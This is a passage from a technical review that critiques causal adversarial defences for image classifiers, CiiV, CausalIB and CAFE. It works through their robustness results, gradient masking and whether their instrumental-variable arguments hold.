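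CiiV beats adversarial training by about three points on clean accuracy and by 3.6 points under PGD. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, its lead shrinks to 0.05 points, or five images in a test set of 10,000. A randomized network's score could easily vary by that much between evaluations. By these figures, the two methods tie on robustness in the l∞ setting, which is still impressive for a network trained without adversarial examples.

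The l2 results are much stranger. AutoAttack lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 28 points and CiiV's by only 4, although the two were level under the l∞ attack. Some difference is expected because adversarial training used only l∞ perturbations. The l2 budget is also fairly small on CIFAR-10. But a 27-point gap between the two networks still needs explaining.

One explanation is that CiiV really does resist l2 perturbations. Randomized smoothing also loses little accuracy in this column, and its noise comes with a mathematical guarantee against small enough l2 changes. The other is that the randomness disrupts the attack, and a result in the June version suggests this. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters a label, CiiV's accuracy was 75.23%, slightly above its clean accuracy of 75.00%. Finding adversarial examples can't make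 a classifier more accurate, so the attack must have achieved practically nothing, and the small rise is presumably chance variation between masks. The score would be the same whether the network was out of the attack's reach at the settings used or the search failed on a noisy target.

Tang and colleagues argue that randomized smoothing is not a valid case of CiiV because its noise lacks a biological basis and it has no consistency loss. But neither is a requirement for an instrumental variable. Gaussian noise is as independent of hidden confounders as a random mask is, so the causal argument should apply to both methods or to neither.

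They also checked whether their attacks were flawed. As they gradually raised the budget to 96/255, PGD eventually reduced every network's accuracy to zero, as it should when an attacker can change much of the image. CiiV's accuracy kept falling with more PGD steps until it levelled off at about 100, so the ten-step figures in the table somewhat overstate its robustness. These checks can expose a defence that blocks gradients altogether, but they are less informative about one that only makes gradients noisy, because a large enough budget lets an attack succeed even with a poor gradient.

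CiiV's accuracy was 55.62% when PGD targeted the wrong class that the network considered most likely, 71.05% when it targeted a random class and 74.37% when it targeted the least likely one. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar categories share similar surroundings, which the attacker exploits. That may be so, but similar categories also look alike, as cats and dogs do with their fur, ears and four legs. A classifier that used only the objects would still separate cats from dogs by a narrower margin than cats from lorries, so we should expect this ordering with or without confounding.

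### Harder datasets

CiiV compares somewhat better with adversarial training on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. It does worse on mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 more varied photographs in 100 classes, which the team scaled to 64 × 64 pixels.

| | CIFAR-100, clean | AutoAttack l∞ | AutoAttack l2 | mini-ImageNet, clean | AutoAttack l∞ | AutoAttack l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiiV | 58.88% | 23.05% | 55.40% | 49.18% | 8.73% | 46.08% |
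| PGD adversarial training | 56.48% | 20.04% | 28.96% | 49.79% | 13.52% | 31.92% |
| CiiV + RandAug | 59.26% | 25.59% | 55.81% | 51.65% | 18.87% | 48.47% |
| CiiV + PGD adversarial training | 51.73% | 32.01% | 49.39% | 42.85% | 19.30% | 39.72% |

On clean mini-ImageNet images, an ordinary network reaches 71.17% accuracy and CiiV scores 22 points lower. Under the l∞ attack, CiiV classifies fewer than one image in eleven correctly. Adversarial training loses about as much clean accuracy but classifies roughly one image in seven correctly under the same attack. It also does better under ten-step PGD, with 16.57% against CiiV's 9.02%. Mini-ImageNet images are closer to everyday photographs than CIFAR-10 images are, and they have more background and more room for the accidental associations that CiiV is meant to remove. If confounding were the main weakness, we might have expected CiiV to do comparatively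 well on them.

This result is easy to miss in the "overall" scores that Tang and colleagues use to rank the methods. Each score averages clean accuracy and the accuracies under four attacks (FGSM, PGD and the two versions of AutoAttack). On mini-ImageNet, CiiV scores 26.41 and adversarial training 26.40, because CiiV's 14-point lead in the l2 column makes up for its losses under PGD and the l∞ version of AutoAttack. The tie therefore depends on the l2 column, which is the hardest to interpret. The l2 budget of 0.5 is also less demanding here than on CIFAR-10. Changing every value of a 64 × 64 colour image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 3.5, seven times the budget, while the same change to a CIFAR-10 image gives about three and a half times the budget.

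### Combining CiiV with other methods

CiiV consists of an input layer and an extra loss term, so it can be added to other methods. Adding it to adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the l∞ version of AutoAttack from 43.18% to 54.21% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The gain was 12 points on CIFAR-100 and about 6 on mini-ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell by 7 points. If these gains persist under attacks built for randomized networks, they would be a strong reason to use CiiV, even for someone who rejects the causal argument.

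Tang and colleagues present CiiV as a proactive defence and compare adversarial training to passive immunization against known attacks. However, their highest accuracies under l∞ attacks come from networks that were also trained on adversarial examples. The margin is small on mini-ImageNet, where they also tested CiiV with RandAug, which applies random transformations to the training images. This version came within half a point of the adversarially trained combination under AutoAttack and was nearly 9 points more accurate on clean images.

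RandAug is not a defence by itself, since networks trained with it alone had an overall score of 15.22 on mini-ImageNet, barely above the 14.51 of an ordinary network. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave 0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Yet adding either of them to CiiV raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under the l∞ version of AutoAttack by about four points, and RandAug more than doubled that accuracy on mini-ImageNet. Tang and his co-authors take the success with RandAug as proof that CiiV does not need to observe confounders. A simpler explanation is that CiiV's networks were overfitting to their training images and more varied images helped. RandAug also raised clean accuracy on all three datasets, which fits this explanation. The causal account does not obviously predict that rise, because if the masks had already removed most of the confounding, random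 transformations would have little left to improve.

CiiV also improved robustness over ordinary training with two other architectures, VGG13 and the much larger WideResNet-34-10. But on WideResNet-34-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack with the 8/255 budget was 38.24%, five points lower than with ResNet-18. Adversarial training usually benefits from a larger network, which has more capacity to fit the perturbed images. With CiiV, a larger network may be better able to detect the small signal that remains beneath the noise, including the attacker's perturbation. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Tuning may also have contributed to the drop, since settings chosen for ResNet-18 may not suit a network of another size.

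## Whether random masks identify a causal effect

Whether CiiV's masks work as an instrumental variable depends on what they change and which outcome we measure. CiiV's accuracy under attack does not show that they do, because a defence can succeed for reasons other than the one its designers give.

### The argument for masks

Tang and colleagues use a random number generator to choose each mask without reference to the picture, so the mask is independent of any confounder in it. Card could not guarantee this independence for his instrument, growing up near a college.

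To justify the exclusion condition, they assume that confounding patterns are local and that causal features are large structures. A mask either keeps a small patch of texture or misses it, so the patch gives no steady signal from one mask to the next, while the outline of a dog changes only gradually. They conclude that masks can affect the prediction only through causal features. They also reason that an object becomes easier to recognize as more of its contour is visible, so they assume that the causal part of the network's output is proportional to the mask's coverage, the fraction of pixels it keeps, and that the confounding part is not.

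These assumptions cover only confounding by fragile patterns, so masks would not remove confounding by larger objects, such as the keyboard beside a monitor.

### The label does not respond to the mask

The numerator of the instrumental-variable ratio is the instrument's effect on the outcome, which is zero if the outcome is the true label. Annotators labelled the images before anyone masked them, and masking doesn't change the labels. Random masks therefore have no association with the labels, and the ratio is zero however closely the pixels are related to the class. Tang and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but it follows from the formula they give for the linear case.

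In the earlier example with y = 2x + 3c, the instrument r helped produce x, which in turn affected y. Suppose instead that someone adds r to x after x and y are fixed. The covariance of r with y is then 0 and its covariance with the altered x is 1, so the estimate is 0 instead of 2.

CiiV avoids the zero by using the network's output as the outcome, which does change with the mask. But the result then describes how the network's output responds to missing pixels, which we could also measure by deleting pixels and running the network again. No hidden variable influences both the input and the output of a trained network, so there is no confounding between them for an instrument to remove. The loss is a consistency penalty and does not estimate how images affect labels in the world.

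### Augmentation as an incomplete instrument

Masking is a form of data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the data. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, give a better causal justification for it than the CiiV paper does. They list a fourth condition for an instrument, outcome relevance, which requires the instrument to carry information about the outcome. Other authors rarely state this condition because a standard assumption in causal inference implies it. Augmentation fails the condition when the alteration does not affect the outcome, and the instrumental equation then has many solutions, including the true function. Akbar and colleagues therefore add ordinary prediction error to help choose among the solutions, and call the method "IV-like" regression.

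A made-up example shows how this can work. Let x₁ stand for shape and x₂ for texture, with

y = 2x₁ + 3c

x₂ = c + e

where x₁, c and e are independent and have variance 1. Texture has no effect on y, but ordinary regression gives it a coefficient of 1.5 because it carries information about c. Now add random noise r to x₂ and leave y alone. If the errors must be unrelated to r, the coefficient on x₂ has to be zero, since the prediction would otherwise move with r while y stayed put. The same requirement places no restriction on the coefficient of x₁. Minimizing prediction error then gives x₁ its correct coefficient of 2.

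Ordinary training on the altered data helps even without the instrumental equation. Noise of variance 4 lowers the coefficient on x₂ from 1.5 to 0.5. Akbar and colleagues proved more generally that, in linear models with normally distributed variables, augmentation that leaves the outcome unchanged never increases the confounding bias and reduces it only if the augmentation disturbs the spurious features.

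CiiV's training loss has a similar form, with cross-entropy as the prediction error and the consistency loss in place of the instrumental equation. In the example, requiring the same prediction for two values of r would also set the texture coefficient to zero. This is probably the best argument for CiiV, but it requires the noise to affect only texture. If noise of variance 4 affects both features, plain training gives 0.4 for shape and 0.5 for texture, so the model relies more on texture than on shape, the reverse of before. Requiring full consistency would set both coefficients to zero. Masking does less damage to photographs, since a picture missing 5% of its pixels still shows the same object, but the theorem gives no reason to expect masks to favour shape.

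Akbar and colleagues also tried augmentation as a plain instrument. They used 12 existing datasets in which 3 × 3 pixel images on a laptop screen affect the voltage in a light sensor. A hidden variable controls two LEDs, one of which affects the camera recording the image and the other the sensor. The experimenters recorded that variable, so one can work out the true effect and score each method against it. A perfect causal estimate scores 0, and by the scoring formula, a model that ignored the image would score 0.5.

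| Average error score | Rotations and flips | Shuffled pixels | Gaussian noise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Regression on augmented data | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| Augmentation as a plain instrument | 0.689 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.640 |
| IV-like regression | 0.623 | 0.527 | 0.639 | 0.509 |

With shuffled pixels or Gaussian noise, the plain instrument did worse than ordinary regression, as we would expect when an equation has too many solutions. IV-like regression did much better, but it differed from simple augmentation by no more than the standard errors of about 0.08. The IV-like row uses one of three methods for choosing the weight on prediction error, and the other two gave similar results. Even the best averages are no better than the 0.5 a model would get by ignoring the image. Augmentation clearly reduced the confounding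 bias, but it was far from identifying the effect.

In another experiment, colour predicted the labels of handwritten digits during training, and the correlation reversed at test time. Small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position improved accuracy on the reversed data. This supports the idea that augmentation can weaken a spurious pattern, though a shift in the data is a much milder test than an attacker who searches for the worst change.

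Akbar and colleagues found that, in their linear setting, IV-like regression is equivalent to training against the worst augmentation of a limited size. Adversarial training has the same min-max form, but uses allowed pixel changes instead of allowed augmentations. By analogy, CiiV might prepare a network for the worst mask, but that would not guarantee robustness to the worst perturbation of 8/255.

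### What the consistency loss penalizes

The October version of CiiV's loss looks more specific than ordinary consistency training because it multiplies each output by the coverage of the other mask. In the linear model of Tang and colleagues, the output under mask i is

Y_i = α_i · D + K

where α_i is the coverage, D the causal part and K the confounding part. They do not write out what happens when this goes into the loss, but the algebra is short:

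|α_j · Y_i − α_i · Y_j| = |α_j − α_i| · |K|

The causal part, D, cancels in the loss, as intended. For example, with coverages of 0.5 and 0.3, a causal part of 4 and a confounding part of 1, the outputs are 0.5 · 4 + 1 = 3 and 0.3 · 4 + 1 = 2.2, and the loss is |0.3 · 3 − 0.5 · 2.2| = 0.2.

The penalty on K depends on the difference between the two coverages, which is small for the default masks. All nine mask positions keep about 95% of a CIFAR-10 image, so the factor |α_j − α_i| is around 0.01. Twelve of the 36 pairs of positions have exactly the same expected coverage, namely the six pairs of corner positions and the six pairs of positions near the middle of a side. For those pairs, the loss penalises K only through chance differences in how many pixels each mask deletes. The large weight on the loss late in training partly makes up for the small penalty, but it also multiplies every other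 inconsistency.

The model would also allow a direct estimate of the causal part, (Y_i − Y_j) / (α_i − α_j), which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the example. Tang and colleagues avoided this subtraction because they expected it to produce conflicting gradients. Their masks would also make the instrument weak. At coverages of 0.95 and 0.94, the outputs are 4.80 and 4.76, and an error of +0.05 in the first output would raise the estimate from 4 to 9.

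All of this assumes that K is the same under every mask. That conflicts with the argument for exclusion, in which confounding patterns break up when the mask changes. Masks delete grass as well as dog, so K should vary. Writing K_i and K_j for its two values, the loss becomes

|α_j · K_i − α_i · K_j|

If both masks keep 95% of the pixels and a pattern contributes 1 under one mask and 0 under the other, the loss is 0.95, nearly a hundred times the loss for a constant pattern. The loss can therefore suppress patterns that some masks wipe out, which is closer to the verbal argument than to the equations. However, a mask that deletes only 5% of the pixels rarely wipes out a patch.

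A pattern spread evenly over the image gets no penalty, because masking weakens it in proportion to the area covered, which makes the two terms equal. This proportional response is supposed to mark a causal feature, but an l∞ perturbation may show it too. Such a perturbation usually alters pixels all over the image, and in a linear unit each altered pixel adds its own small amount, so deleting 5% of the pixels at random removes about 5% of the attack's effect. Meanwhile, a small feature that does identify an object, such as a beak, may get a penalty because one mask happened to cover it.

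The shortcut of halving all the features and doubling the final layer's weights removes no confounding either, because it halves D and K alike.

### Which features a mask disturbs

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state when altering a finished image is as good as intervening on the scene. In their graph, a hidden common cause affects both the surroundings and the class. For example, the country where someone takes a photograph affects both the landscape and which animals appear in it. The surroundings and the class each produce their own features in the image. An augmentation simulates an intervention if it gives the same image as changing the surroundings' features before the image is formed and leaving the animal's features alone. Random colour changes might come close to this when colour comes mainly from the landscape.

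Retinal masks do not meet this condition, since they delete pixels from a cow as readily as from the pasture behind it. Ilse and colleagues accept that real augmentations will often damage features of the class, but argue that training can still benefit if the augmentation weakens the spurious influence more than it damages the useful signal. Masks might therefore work without meeting the condition, but someone would have to measure both effects to find out.

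They choose augmentations by training a network to predict the surroundings from altered images and picking the alteration that makes this hardest. One could similarly test whether the masks hide the spurious pattern in the Confounded-Toy dataset, where that pattern is known, by training a network to predict the most common block colour from masked images. I don't expect the masks to hide this colour, because by the printed formula even a block in the corner farthest from the mask's centre keeps about 10 of its 16 pixels on average.

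 The exposure noise might hide more.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and Gresele (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give firmer support for comparing two altered versions of one image. They divide the hidden causes of an image into content, which the augmentation leaves unchanged, and style, which it may change. Under certain conditions, they proved, such pairs are enough to recover the content up to an invertible mapping, even if content and style depend on each other. This is encouraging for consistency training on confounded data, but the choice of augmentation determines what counts as content. A faint texture that survives every mask would be content in this sense, although Tang and colleagues would call it a confounder.

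### Training without the consistency loss

Tang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with CiiV's retinal sampling layer but without the consistency loss. This experiment helps show how much the causal term contributes.

| CIFAR-100 | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.53% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | 54.63% | 20.21% | 18.50% |
| Sampling layer only | 61.88% | 20.29% | 18.32% |
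| Full CiiV | 58.88% | 23.63% | 23.05% |

The sampling layer alone accounts for 18.32 of the 23.05 points under AutoAttack, or about four fifths of the measured robustness. It also scores within 0.2 points of randomized smoothing, which Tang and colleagues do not regard as a causal intervention. The consistency loss adds 4.7 points under AutoAttack and lowers clean accuracy by 3 points.

They reply that the sampling layer itself approximates CiiV with every coverage set to 1, because training on one label under many masks also teaches the network to ignore unstable patterns. If that were enough, other random transformations should help similarly, but RandAug alone scores barely better than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet.

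Their October experiments on CIFAR-10 point to the exposure noise instead. Replacing the default mask function with 5/√d, which removes almost nothing if the team ran it as printed, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack only from 43.23% to 41.05%. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell much further, from 57.25% to 37.87%, when the number of noise draws per pixel value rose from one to five, which averages out more of the noise. Clean accuracy rose from 82.44% to 88.29%. Some of the difference under AutoAttack may come from noise disrupting the attack.

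The gain from the consistency loss doesn't require a causal explanation either. In a linear unit with 3,072 inputs, an aligned shift has at most 55 times the effect of a typical random one. Penalizing the response to noise therefore also lowers the limit on what an attack can do, provided the useful signal shrinks less. The limit is loose, though, and a network steady under random noise may still be easy to attack.

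## Noise in a feature layer as the instrument: CausalIB

Hua and colleagues took the idea of a random instrument from CiiV but applied the randomness to learned features instead of pixels, because they thought intervening on features was more rational. Their defence, CausalIB, adds Gaussian noise to a feature layer and compares the network's outputs under different draws of the noise. It extends the variational information bottleneck (VIB), an older method that already adds noise at that layer. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) uses almost the same name for a different method, which learns simplified variables that preserve causal relations.

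### The information bottleneck

An information bottleneck is a training objective that keeps features informative about the label while limiting how much they retain of the image. With X the image, Y the label and Z the features, the loss is

L_IB = −I(Z; Y) + α · I(Z; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and α sets the strength of the compression. Mutual information is hard to calculate in a deep network, so VIB replaces both terms with bounds. For each image, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every feature, draws a random value from that normal distribution, and classifies the image from the drawn values. The loss becomes

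L_VIB = cross-entropy + α · KL(N(μ, σ²), N(0, 1))

summed over the features. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and for a single feature it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A precise feature with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 costs about 6.3, while a vague one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 costs 0.5.

If the noise is large compared with the shift that a perturbation causes in μ, the perturbation should make little difference. But the loss does not guarantee that the shift will be small. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) points out that bottleneck losses do not explicitly penalize errors on perturbed images.

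They also built a toy problem with two features. The first, x₁, ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the label. The second, x₂, ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only one bit, the sign of x₁, and discard x₂. But their VIB classifier also used x₂, and shifting x₂ by 1 fooled it. This supports Hua and colleagues' complaint that compression alone leaves robust and non-robust features entangled.

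### From noise to slopes

VIB averages over its random samples, whereas CausalIB also uses the differences between them. Hua and colleagues treat the noise r as an instrument, on the grounds that it is independent of style and affects the prediction only through x. In their linear graph, w_xy is the effect of x on the prediction and w_sy the effect of style. Adding noise r shifts x by w_rx · r, and so shifts the prediction by w_rx · w_xy · r. The style of an image stays the same whatever the noise, so it cancels when they subtract the output without noise. Dividing by the noise gives a slope for each draw i, with x_rᵢ standing for x after the noise rᵢ has shifted it:

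slope_i = (Y[x_rᵢ] − Y[x]) / rᵢ = w_rx · w_xy

The training loss penalizes differences between the slopes for different draws:

L_CausalIB = L_VIB + β · Σ |slope_i − slope_j|

Hua and colleagues say the extra term encourages the network to learn w_xy undisturbed by w_sy, but their equations don't support this. Every slope in their linear model equals w_rx · w_xy, whatever the value of w_sy. The penalty is therefore zero however strongly style affects the prediction, and minimizing it does not reduce the network's reliance on style. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a linear causal model describes a highly nonlinear network poorly, but the penalty fails even if the linear model is correct.

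The noise is also added to both content and style features, so a slope mixes the responses to both. As with CiiV, the outcome has to be the network's output, because the noise would not change the true label.

### Equal slopes and sensitivity

The penalty does have an effect on nonlinear functions. Take a single feature z, currently at 0, and two noise draws, 0.1 and −0.2.

| Output | Slope for r = 0.1 | Slope for r = −0.2 | Difference | Change in output if z moves by 0.05 |
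|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100z | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| z² | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0025 |

The steep line gets no penalty, although a tiny shift in the feature changes its output by 5 and could easily flip a decision. The curve gets a penalty although its output barely moves. In general, for small noise, the slope is about f′(z) + ½f″(z) · r, so the difference between two slopes is about ½|f″(z)| · |rᵢ − rⱼ|. The first derivative, which determines the output's sensitivity, cancels. The penalty therefore encourages local linearity but does not limit sensitivity.

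With many features, r is a vector, and the result depends on how one divides by it. Hua and colleagues write r as a single number and say only that they take its magnitude to be the intensity of the noise. Suppose they divide by the length of the noise vector, and the output is 100z₁, so a second feature, z₂, has no effect. Noise along z₁ gives a slope of 100 and noise along z₂ gives a slope of 0, so the steep line now gets a large penalty. On this reading, CausalIB resembles CiiV's consistency loss and discourages strong responses to noise.

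That defence would be more useful but still not causal, since the penalty would shrink the response to content as well as to style. It would also apply only to the part of the network after the noise. Hua and colleagues put the noise in the last layer, so a pixel perturbation passes through every earlier layer first. If those layers turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features, a smooth final step offers little protection. *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* instead applies a bottleneck penalty, based on a different measure of dependence, to every intermediate layer, and includes a proof that the penalty reduces the classifier's sensitivity to adversarial examples.

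### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Hua and colleagues ran their main CIFAR-10 experiments on AlexNet, an early and fairly simple convolutional network, with an l∞ budget of 8/255. They re-implemented CiiV on the same network.

| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.06% | 30.48% | 0.12% | 0.0% |
| VIB | 91.93% | 41.89% | 22.81% | 18.60% |
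| CiiV, re-implemented | 89.50% | 52.95% | 33.62% | 26.33% |
| CausalIB | 91.76% | 54.11% | 35.89% | 28.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | 85.39% | 65.91% | 61.20% | not reported |

Under AutoAttack, CausalIB scores about ten points higher than VIB and about two points higher than CiiV. Adversarial training outperforms CausalIB by 25 points under PGD, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, but its clean accuracy is six points lower.

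The 61.20% for adversarial training is surprisingly high. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 45.8% under 20-step PGD with the same budget, and we wouldn't expect AlexNet to beat it by 15 points. Perhaps the attack was weaker here, in which case it probably overstated CausalIB's robustness too. The AutoAttack column is more trustworthy, but it has no entry for adversarial training, so we can't tell from it how large the gap is.

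CausalIB's narrow lead over CiiV under AutoAttack may depend on how Hua and colleagues tuned CiiV. Their re-implementation of CiiV scored 34.20% on WideResNet-34-10 and 33.14% on ResNet34, against 34.66% and 34.32% for CausalIB. Tang and colleagues had originally measured 38.24% for CiiV on WideResNet-34-10 and 43.23% on ResNet-18, both higher than CausalIB's scores. The re-implementation had higher clean accuracy than Tang and colleagues' ResNet-18, which suggests weaker noise. Tang and colleagues also gained clean accuracy and lost robustness when they averaged over more noise draws. Under PGD on WideResNet-34-10, CiiV was slightly ahead of CausalIB, with 43.66% against 43.05%.

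On CIFAR-10, CausalIB's clean accuracy was 3.7 points higher than ordinary training's. We would expect a loss if the defence had removed patterns that are spurious but predictive. The noise probably reduced overfitting, as VIB's did. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet34, clean accuracy fell from 70.10% to 52.58%, about four points below VIB's, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.12%, compared with 8.49% for VIB and 18.34% for CiiV.

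Hua and colleagues also ran the l2 version of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where CiiV and CausalIB both scored about 70%. The only AutoAttack budget they state is 8/255, or about 0.03. An l2 perturbation that small should not reduce an undefended network's accuracy to 0%, as this attack did. The budget was presumably larger, but without knowing it we can't compare these scores with Tang and colleagues'.

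### How much the slope penalty adds

On MNIST, CausalIB scored 53.71% under 20-step PGD and 95.10% under AutoAttack. The attacks had different perturbation budgets, 50/255 for PGD and 8/255 for AutoAttack, so these scores don't show which attack is stronger. A budget of 8/255 is very small for black-and-white digits, and even an undefended network kept 56.01% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Hua and colleagues varied the weights α and β on MNIST, using a three-layer network and the larger budget. The rows below with β = 0 have no slope penalty. Of these, the row with α = 0.01 is the VIB result from their main comparison, since they say VIB worked best at that value.

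| α (compression) | β (slope penalty) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.11% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 94.62% | 16.88% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 98.70% | 41.84% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 95.62% | 29.65% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 98.41% | 38.98% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 98.85% | 53.71% |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 92.69% | 20.49% |

The bottleneck provides most of the robustness. Compression alone gives about 40%, whereas the slope penalty alone gives 17%, and less with larger values of β. Adding the penalty to compression raises robustness by almost 15 points at α = 0.05 but lowers it by 12 points at α = 0.01. The three other values of β tested at α = 0.01 also gave lower robustness than VIB.

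Feature scale may explain part of this pattern. The network can reduce the slope penalty without becoming more robust by making its features larger relative to the noise, just as it can reduce CiiV's consistency loss by rescaling its features. The KL term penalizes large features, so the slope penalty should work better with stronger compression. That would explain the poor result at α = 0, but not why the slope penalty does harm at 0.01. A term that separated content from style ought to help at both settings. Hua and colleagues list reliance on empirical tuning as one of the method's shortcomings.

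Adversarial training with PGD reached 69.84% under the same attack on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, it reached 41.87%, compared with 14.06% for CausalIB and 15.01% for CiiV.

### Gradient masking in bottleneck models

A year before CausalIB appeared, Korshunova and colleagues gave reasons to distrust such scores. Earlier work had found that bottleneck models could outperform adversarial training under PGD with no loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova's team, which included Alexander Alemi, lead author of the original VIB paper, repeated the tests with stronger attacks and concluded that gradient masking had probably inflated the earlier results.

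On MNIST, they attacked VIB networks using 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.2, and accuracy fell to zero as they restarted the attack from more random points. This matters for CausalIB because Hua and colleagues used almost the same budget (50/255, or 0.196), and both teams used three-layer networks and preferred a compression weight of 0.01. Hua and colleagues' figure of 41.84% for VIB could therefore well be too high because of too few restarts. CausalIB's 53.71% may be too high for the same reason, but they did not report its accuracy with more restarts.

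Another warning sign came from FGSM with a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should exceed the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Some VIB networks did, which means their gradients gave the attack poor directions.

On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues tested the conditional entropy bottleneck, a variant that compares the features with a separate normal distribution for each class. Under ordinary 20-step PGD, some of their undefended networks scored higher than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one. Korshunova and colleagues then combined two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks with one that targets the wrong classes in turn, using several restarts. Accuracy fell to zero for the undefended networks and to 15.8% for the best bottleneck network. Results differed widely between training runs that varied only in the random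 seed. The study did not settle whether bottlenecks give any real gain over ordinary training.

Hua and colleagues cite this work and offer four checks against masking, two of which are the same comparison between FGSM and PGD. PGD is stronger than FGSM on CausalIB, as it should be, and very large budgets reduce accuracy to chance or below. These checks are useful, but a model with noisy gradients can pass both. The remaining check requires a white-box attack to beat a black-box attack. For CausalIB, the two forms of PGD left accuracies of 35.89% and 36.02%, a difference well within the reported variation. VIB fails the check under FGSM, where the black-box attack left 39.40% accuracy and the white-box attack left 41.89%.

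Hua and colleagues' appendix also describes an "adaptive" attack, but this is the standard Carlini–Wagner attack with 20 steps. It left CausalIB with 35.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as under PGD. An attack adapted to the defence would account for the noise, for instance by averaging gradients over many draws, and they describe no such averaging. If they used only the feature means at test time, there would be no noise to average over, but the attack would still need more restarts and different losses. The AutoAttack results are the best evidence that CausalIB has some robustness beyond gradient masking, though the reported accuracies are probably too high.

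### The journal version

The team published a longer, peer-reviewed account, *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* (Yan, Hua and colleagues, 2025), in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. The method still uses instrumental variables to divide features into robust and non-robust parts within a bottleneck. The article adds Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of more varied photographs, to the four datasets of the 2022 preprint. The method now works as a module for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, as well as for convolutional networks. In the abstract, the team claims significant gains against "multiple adversarial attacks" but mentions no adaptive attack.

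The most important addition is using CausalIB in adversarial training, which the 2022 preprint left for future work. Korshunova and colleagues had also suggested combining bottlenecks with adversarial training or with a curvature penalty. In its one-dimensional form, CausalIB's slope penalty is close to such a curvature penalty. *IB-RAR* (2023), which describes another bottleneck regularizer, likewise reports gains with and without adversarial training. Gains on top of adversarial training are usually easier to trust, because adversarially trained networks tend to have smooth loss surfaces on which gradient attacks work well. However, added noise could make the gradients unreliable again.

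Such gains would still not confirm the causal explanation. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) repeats the claim that interventions in the style of instrumental variables separate causal from spurious features. One could test this claim for CausalIB on Korshunova and colleagues' toy problem by checking whether the slope penalty makes the classifier drop x₂. The one-dimensional form of the penalty should not do this, since a linear classifier incurs zero penalty whatever weight it gives to x₂.

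## Instrumental-variable regression on adversarial features: CAFE

CiiV and CausalIB both draw their instruments from a random number generator. Kim and colleagues instead used the change that an adversarial perturbation causes in a network's features. They studied why adversarially trained networks still fail on many perturbed images, and used what they found to develop CAFE, an extra loss term added to adversarial training. CAFE is based on a calculation from econometrics, but changes it in ways that matter for the causal claim.

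### A game between a model and a test function

The moment condition has to hold for every test function g of the instrument, and there are infinitely many of these. *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments* (2018) replaces them with a single worst case: if even the worst g shows no association with the errors of the model h, no other g does. Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, developed this idea into a zero-sum game:

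min over h, max over g of E[(y − h(x)) · g(r)]

The modeller chooses h, and an opponent chooses g to expose any remaining association between the errors and the instrument r. In this literature, "adversarial" refers to that opponent, not to attacks on images.

In the earlier linear example, x = c + r and y = 2x + 3c. Let the model be h(x) = bx and the test function g(r) = ar, with a between −1 and 1. The average product of the model's error and the test function is then (2 − b)a. The opponent maximises this by setting a to 1 or −1, which gives the modeller a loss of |2 − b|. The loss is 1.5 for the ordinary regression slope of 3.5 and 0 for the causal slope of 2. At b = 2, the remaining errors have no association with r, so no choice of a can increase the loss.

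Dikkala and colleagues subtract the average of g² to penalise large test functions. In the example this average is a², and the modeller's loss becomes (2 − b)²/4. Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel (2019) had already used neural networks for both players in *Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis*. They weighted a similar penalty by the squared errors and found it crucial for solving the game.

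Their toy problem shows what the game is for. The data follow

x = r + 2c

y = max(x/5, x) − 2c + noise

where r, c and the noise are independent standard normal variables. The true curve has a slope of 0.2 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Ordinary regression subtracts 0.8 from both, because c averages 0.4x at a given x. A standard network trained on enough data would therefore learn slopes of about −0.6 and 0.2, and conclude that raising a negative x lowers y.

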